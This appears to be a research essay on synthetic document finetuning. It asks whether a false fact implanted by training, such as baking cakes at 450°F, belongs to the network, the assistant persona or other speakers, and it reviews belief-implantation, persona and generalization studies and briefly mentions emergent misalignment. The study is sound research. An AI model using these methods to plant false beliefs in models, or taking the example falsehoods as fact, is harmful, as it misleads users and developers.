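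The other source of uncertainty is variation between claims, which more prompts don't reduce. Suppose the gap between a claim and its known facts varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.2. With only five claims of a given type, the average gap would be uncertain by about ±0.25, which is too much to be useful. With 20 claims, the uncertainty falls to about ±0.09. Subtle technical claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff would be the best to start with. The assistant usually accepts them after SDF, so there is something to trace, and the network also has a true version that other speakers could go back to. At $80 per claim, the documents for 20 claims of each type would cost about $3,200.

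The possible results point to different holders:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The claim appears and disappears with the known facts in all six roles | The network |
| The assistant uses the claim, while the user, the baker in the story and the recipe page keep to the truth | The assistant |
| Whether a baker uses the claim depends on how her own story has developed, much more than it does for the known facts | A character in one conversation |
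| Any speaker uses the claim once it has come up in a conversation, and rarely before | The conversation |
| False claims that the training never mentioned rise as much as the trained one | No holder, because the model has become credulous |
| Characters in stories use the claim, while the assistant and the recipe page don't | No holder, because the network treats the claim as fiction |

To distinguish the conversation from the network, half of the test chats should mention 450°F at an earlier point and half should not.

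Researchers could also train a truth probe on statements by several kinds of speaker, some of whom are wrong, and then apply it in every role. If every persona says 450°F but the probe classifies the claim as true only when the assistant says it, the personas' answers would be evidence that the network holds the belief, while the probe's results would be evidence that the assistant does.

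## Can training tie a claim to one character?

If the assistant gave 450°F after training while users and bakers in stories still gave 350°F, something in the training must have tied the claim to the assistant. Standard synthetic documents contain few clues about whose claim it is, because thousands of textbooks, news stories and recipe pages all agree. But researchers can instead write training text that flags a claim as false, attributes it to one speaker, or tells the model to pretend, and then test which characters make the claim afterwards.

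### Warnings fail where an order to pretend works

Slocum and colleagues first opened every synthetic document with a one-sentence warning that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the false claims and pointed out which parts were wrong. They also tried a prefix that labeled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

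When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily identified them as false. Training on the documents still implanted most claims about as well as before, and was less effective only for egregious ones, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

*Negation Neglect* describes the same effect in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model was trained on documents that presented false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, along with repeated warnings that the claims were false. This training raised the average belief rate across a set of such claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Models given the same documents in their prompt, instead of in their training, recognised the claims as false. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter wondered whether a model would also come to believe something it had read only in a novel, if nobody online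 had pointed out that it was fiction. The researchers replied that they had considered experiments on naturally occurring text but found it hard to rule out other explanations.

It also seems to matter little who makes the claim within a document. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents with famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models believed the claims equally well.

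Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the model on synthetic chats in which the system turn gave the false universe context, labelled it as false, and told the model to pretend in the conversation that it was true. When they tested the model without this system turn, it showed no belief in the claims.

The researchers also tried putting the instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents, and a plain warning in chats. In one of their tests, Context Comparison, they show the model full descriptions of the false world and the real one and ask which is more likely to be true.

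| Training text | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a warning | Weaker belief | Little or no effect |
| Chats with a warning | Weaker belief | No effect |
| Documents with an order to pretend | No belief | Weaker on Context Comparison, but some belief remains |
| Chats with an order to pretend | No belief | No belief |

So neither the chat format nor the order to pretend was enough to block every claim, but the two together were.

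### Where did the claim go?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that telling the model to pretend creates a persona with no commitment to the truth, and that this persona "absorbs" the false information. If they are right, the training changes what this persona says without changing the usual truthful assistant, and the claim belongs to a character who appears only when the model has been told to pretend.

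A simpler explanation is that the network learned very little. Training raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that token. Suppose a network gives "450" a probability of 0.01 in an ordinary document about cakes, but 0.9 after a system turn that describes a world of hot ovens and tells it to play along. Then 1 − p is 0.99 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Because the system turn already makes the assistant's answer likely, training stores little in the weights. This would explain the difference between the formats if the network follows a system turn more reliably than a note at the top of a document.

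Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the trained model a system turn that tells it to pretend some false facts about baking are true, without listing them. The model would supply 450°F if the persona had absorbed the claim, but would have to make something up if the network had learned almost nothing.

Whichever explanation is right, putting the same cue in every training document doesn't automatically limit the claim to contexts with that cue. Slocum and colleagues begin all their standard documents with the same meaningless tag, and their models still use the claims in chats without it.

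Even without an instruction to pretend, it made some difference which speaker's words the network was trained on. When the researchers used plain chats that stated the claim, computing the loss only on the assistant's words implanted the claim less well than training on documents did. Computing the loss on both speakers' words worked as well as documents. Perhaps the claim takes hold more firmly when two speakers treat it as true. But including both speakers also gave the network more text to learn from, and the tests questioned only the assistant.

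### Two speakers with different goals

The best evidence that a network can learn different things about different speakers comes from experiments on behaviour rather than facts. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take $50 or a 50% chance of $100. In every example the assistant chose the riskier option, but none of the examples mentioned risk. When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time and otherwise mostly "aggressive" or "reckless". A model trained on the opposite choices always answered "cautious".

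The trait also spread to the model's descriptions of other people. When asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the model trained on risky choices tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less so than itself. The researchers then added training questions about what six other people would choose, paired with the original GPT-4o's answers. This almost completely stopped the trait from spreading, even to people who weren't in the new examples, and the model still described itself as a risk-taker.

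In the first version, every example was about the assistant, so nothing in the training taught the network to distinguish the assistant from Lucy. The added examples showed other people choosing differently. Documents about the cake claim resemble the first version, since everyone in them agrees on 450°F. By analogy, the claim would probably spread to users and bakers unless the training also included speakers who bake at 350°F. The analogy is loose, though, because a temperature isn't a personal trait.

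In another experiment, the assistant played a game where it had to get the user to say a codeword without saying it first. The codeword never appeared in the training conversations. In half of the data, the assistant played as itself and tried to elicit "bark", perhaps by remarking that trees have hard exteriors. In the other half, the system turn told it to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", a name the researchers invented, and the codeword was "ring". The researchers trained five models this way and five with the codewords swapped.

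Afterwards, they asked each model about its own goals and about Quanta-Lingua's. The models generally matched each codeword to the right character. When asked which of the two was more likely to steer a conversation towards a given codeword, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.82.

These questions referred to Quanta-Lingua in the third person, so the model could report the goal of a character it wasn't playing. It could have learned to behave differently after the words "Simulate Quanta-Lingua" without gaining this ability. The model seems to have stored something about the character that it can also use when playing other speakers.

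On one test, the models answered more accurately about Quanta-Lingua than about themselves. The researchers replaced "you" in the question with an invented name that sounded like a better answer, such as "RingBot" when the codeword was "ring". The models still gave Quanta-Lingua a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.01 for the original GPT-4o. When the researchers replaced Quanta-Lingua's name instead, the models gave "you" only 0.18. Betley and colleagues suspect that models' preconceptions about themselves interfere, and that models have almost none about a character they have never encountered.

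The stored information can also be hard to retrieve when a question gives the behavior instead of the character's name. When asked to list language models known for discussing rings, the models didn't name Quanta-Lingua. So the network has something like an entry under the character's name, rather than a goal with a list of the characters who hold it.

A network can also tie behaviour to something other than a character. In a variant of the game, the codeword depended on whether a made-up region code in the user's message began with 392 or 718. The models pursued both codewords and described their goals about as well as models with a single codeword. The markers that Sutradhar and Roger put around false facts in the prompt are another example. Their trained model named the prompt as its source more often for events after the knowledge cutoff, which they attribute to the model's lack of earlier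 knowledge about those events. So a claim that appears only under certain conditions need not belong to a persona.

### From a description to a role

Training can also give a character new behaviour without including examples of it. The example of Pangolin, the chatbot that answers in German, comes from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models, including the largest version of GPT-3, on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including Pangolin and Aardvark, which replies to a country's name with its international calling code. They then asked the models how one of the chatbots would answer a question, without repeating its description or letting the models reason in writing first.

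The model failed when its training data simply repeated each description. It succeeded on some tasks when the researchers reworded each one in 300 ways. Even when only a tenth of the examples were rewordings, it did significantly better than the untrained model, which scored 2%.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. To write in German, the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately: that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Models sometimes succeeded, and larger ones did better.

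In this experiment, the network learns a fact about a character and uses it when speaking as that character. In the codeword game, the network learns from the character's behaviour and can then state a fact about the character. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that what a network learns about a character is closely connected to how it plays that character.

Berglund and colleagues also gave the model conflicting information about the chatbots from two sources, and it learned to favour the more reliable one. They tested only whether the model recalled the descriptions, not whether it acted on them. Slocum and colleagues found that a source's apparent credibility made no clear difference, but the sources in their documents all supported the same claim, so they did not test how the network handles conflicting sources.

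### When one detail changes the speaker

In these experiments, the training data specified which character a behaviour belonged to. Without that information, training on a narrow subject can change the default speaker instead. For example, the model trained on old-fashioned bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, apparently because the assistant had taken on a nineteenth-century persona. Jan Betley and others call this weird generalization.

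Suppose, for illustration, that a nineteenth-century speaker asked for the number of states says "38" with probability 0.9, and a modern speaker does so with probability 0.001. If training on birds raises the weight of the nineteenth-century speaker from 0.01 to 0.5, the probability of "38" rises from about 0.01 to 0.45. The probability of saying that the telegraph is the fastest way to send news would rise by a similar amount, although neither speaker has learned anything about states or telegraphs.

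*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had already proposed this kind of explanation for a more desirable change. Finetuning the model Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions also made it more truthful in categories it hadn't been trained on. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths. Because the training questions contained no facts that would help with the others, the paper concludes that training makes the model adopt a truthful persona whatever the prompt suggests.

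Such effects are hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer teams from coastal areas of the United States and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually ended up close to each other, with no clear lean in either direction. Saying that both models became some other kind of speaker, such as a devoted sports fan with opinions on everything, doesn't explain much, because we could identify that speaker only after seeing the results.

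Conversations may change the speaker more than documents do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared training on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views with training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on conversations shifted the models' answers less on questions further from the training data, but it still changed their behaviour on a task that measures gender bias. Training on documents changed what the models said about the documents' subjects but not how they behaved on other tasks.

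This is roughly what we would expect if conversations teach the network what sort of person the assistant is, while documents teach it about the world. But the two kinds of training also covered different subjects. Information about factory farming gives a model no reason to act unless it also cares about animals. A model can use an oven temperature directly in a recipe, which may be why Slocum and colleagues' document-trained models used the claims they had learned in practical tasks.

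### A persona that comments on everything it reads

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to create a persona during pre-training, before there was an assistant. They added comments to roughly one in ten of about 500 million documents. The comments average 53 tokens, are written in the first person, and consider the preceding text in light of a written set of values. Each comment follows a special marker that was later used for the assistant too. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless, so that the persona wouldn't appear only alongside harmful text.

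The researchers computed the loss on both the documents and the comments. They intend the documents to teach the network what the world is like and the comments to teach it what the assistant values. Every view the persona expresses therefore appears next to text by people who may disagree, and the marker lets the network tell them apart.

The researchers trained networks with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Some networks had the comments throughout pre-training, some only in its last stage, and some not at all, but all had the same post-training. The networks with comments throughout followed the written values best. They also put truthfulness and justice first when choosing between values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, their advantage over networks that had the comments only in the last stage was about 19 percentage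 points, compared with only about 4 points for smaller networks with less pre-training. Comments in the last stage were enough, however, for networks to resist users' attempts to get harmful answers.

These benefits depended on post-training. They shrank when the researchers kept the same questions but replaced the persona-style answers with ordinary ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training has to bind the assistant to the persona. Apparently, a model can have a persona in its weights without answering as that persona. The ordinary answers may instead have partly overwritten what the model learned from the comments.

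The experiment was about values, so it doesn't show whether a network would keep a factual claim separate in the same way. Researchers could test that by putting 450°F in the comments and 350°F in the recipes they accompany. If the network associated the claim with the marker, it would give 450°F when answering as the assistant but not when writing recipe pages.

### An entry under a name, or a new speaker?

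These results suggest two ways training could make one speaker assert a claim while others don't. The network might store the claim under a character's name. Or training might make the model more likely to simulate a different speaker, who would have made the claim even without the training.

The two explanations involve different factors in the formula for mixing personas. If training stores a claim under one persona's name, it changes P(y | k, c), which describes what that persona says. If training instead makes another persona more likely to be the speaker, it changes P(k | c), the weight of that persona, and leaves the persona's opinions the same.

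| | Stored under a name | A new speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on unrelated subjects | Stay the same | Shift to suit the new speaker |
| Another speaker, asked about the character | Can report the claim | Has learned nothing to report |
| The original speaker, if a prompt restores it | Still doesn't hold the claim | Answers as it did before training |
| Claims that no earlier persona made | Possible | Not possible |

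The codeword game suggests that the network stores a claim under a character's name, because the assistant could report Quanta-Lingua's goal as well as its own. The bird names suggest that training produced a new speaker, because training on a list of birds changed an answer about states. Emergent misalignment, where training on bad advice about one subject makes the assistant malicious in general, also fits the new-speaker explanation, although that training may also have changed how the network represents some facts.

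The Pangolin result depends on both a stored description and an ability the network already had. The network must have stored the description under the chatbot's name, since it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. It could already write as a German speaker, and the description presumably makes it more likely to do so when prompted to answer as Pangolin.

The pretend chats don't settle whether training can tie a claim to one character, because the model might have stored the claim under "the pretender", or the system turn might have made storing it unnecessary. Character training, which gives a model a character's whole voice and worldview, probably also combines a named character with a change in how the model normally speaks.

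The documents behind the cake claim must have added something to the weights rather than only changing the speaker, because hardly any baker in the pre-training text can have recommended 450°F together with frozen butter, vinegar and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Some of the documents' side effects do look like a change of speaker, though. Models trained on such documents became more willing to accept invented minerals and rivers as real, as a more credulous person would.

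The documents also name no particular character who holds the claim. To tie it to the assistant alone, the network would have to learn a distinction that the text doesn't require, and the spread of risk-taking to Lucy suggests that networks don't readily do this. The claim is therefore more likely to spread to other speakers, but the Lucy result concerns a trait, so the claim about ovens still needs its own test.

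Researchers could run such a test by adapting the codeword game. They would train a network on chats in which Quanta-Lingua recommends baking cakes at 450°F and the assistant recommends 350°F, then ask the assistant what Quanta-Lingua would say. If the claim is stored under a name, the assistant should answer 450°F but still recommend 350°F itself. They could then retrain the network without the assistant's 350°F examples and see whether the assistant starts recommending 450°F.
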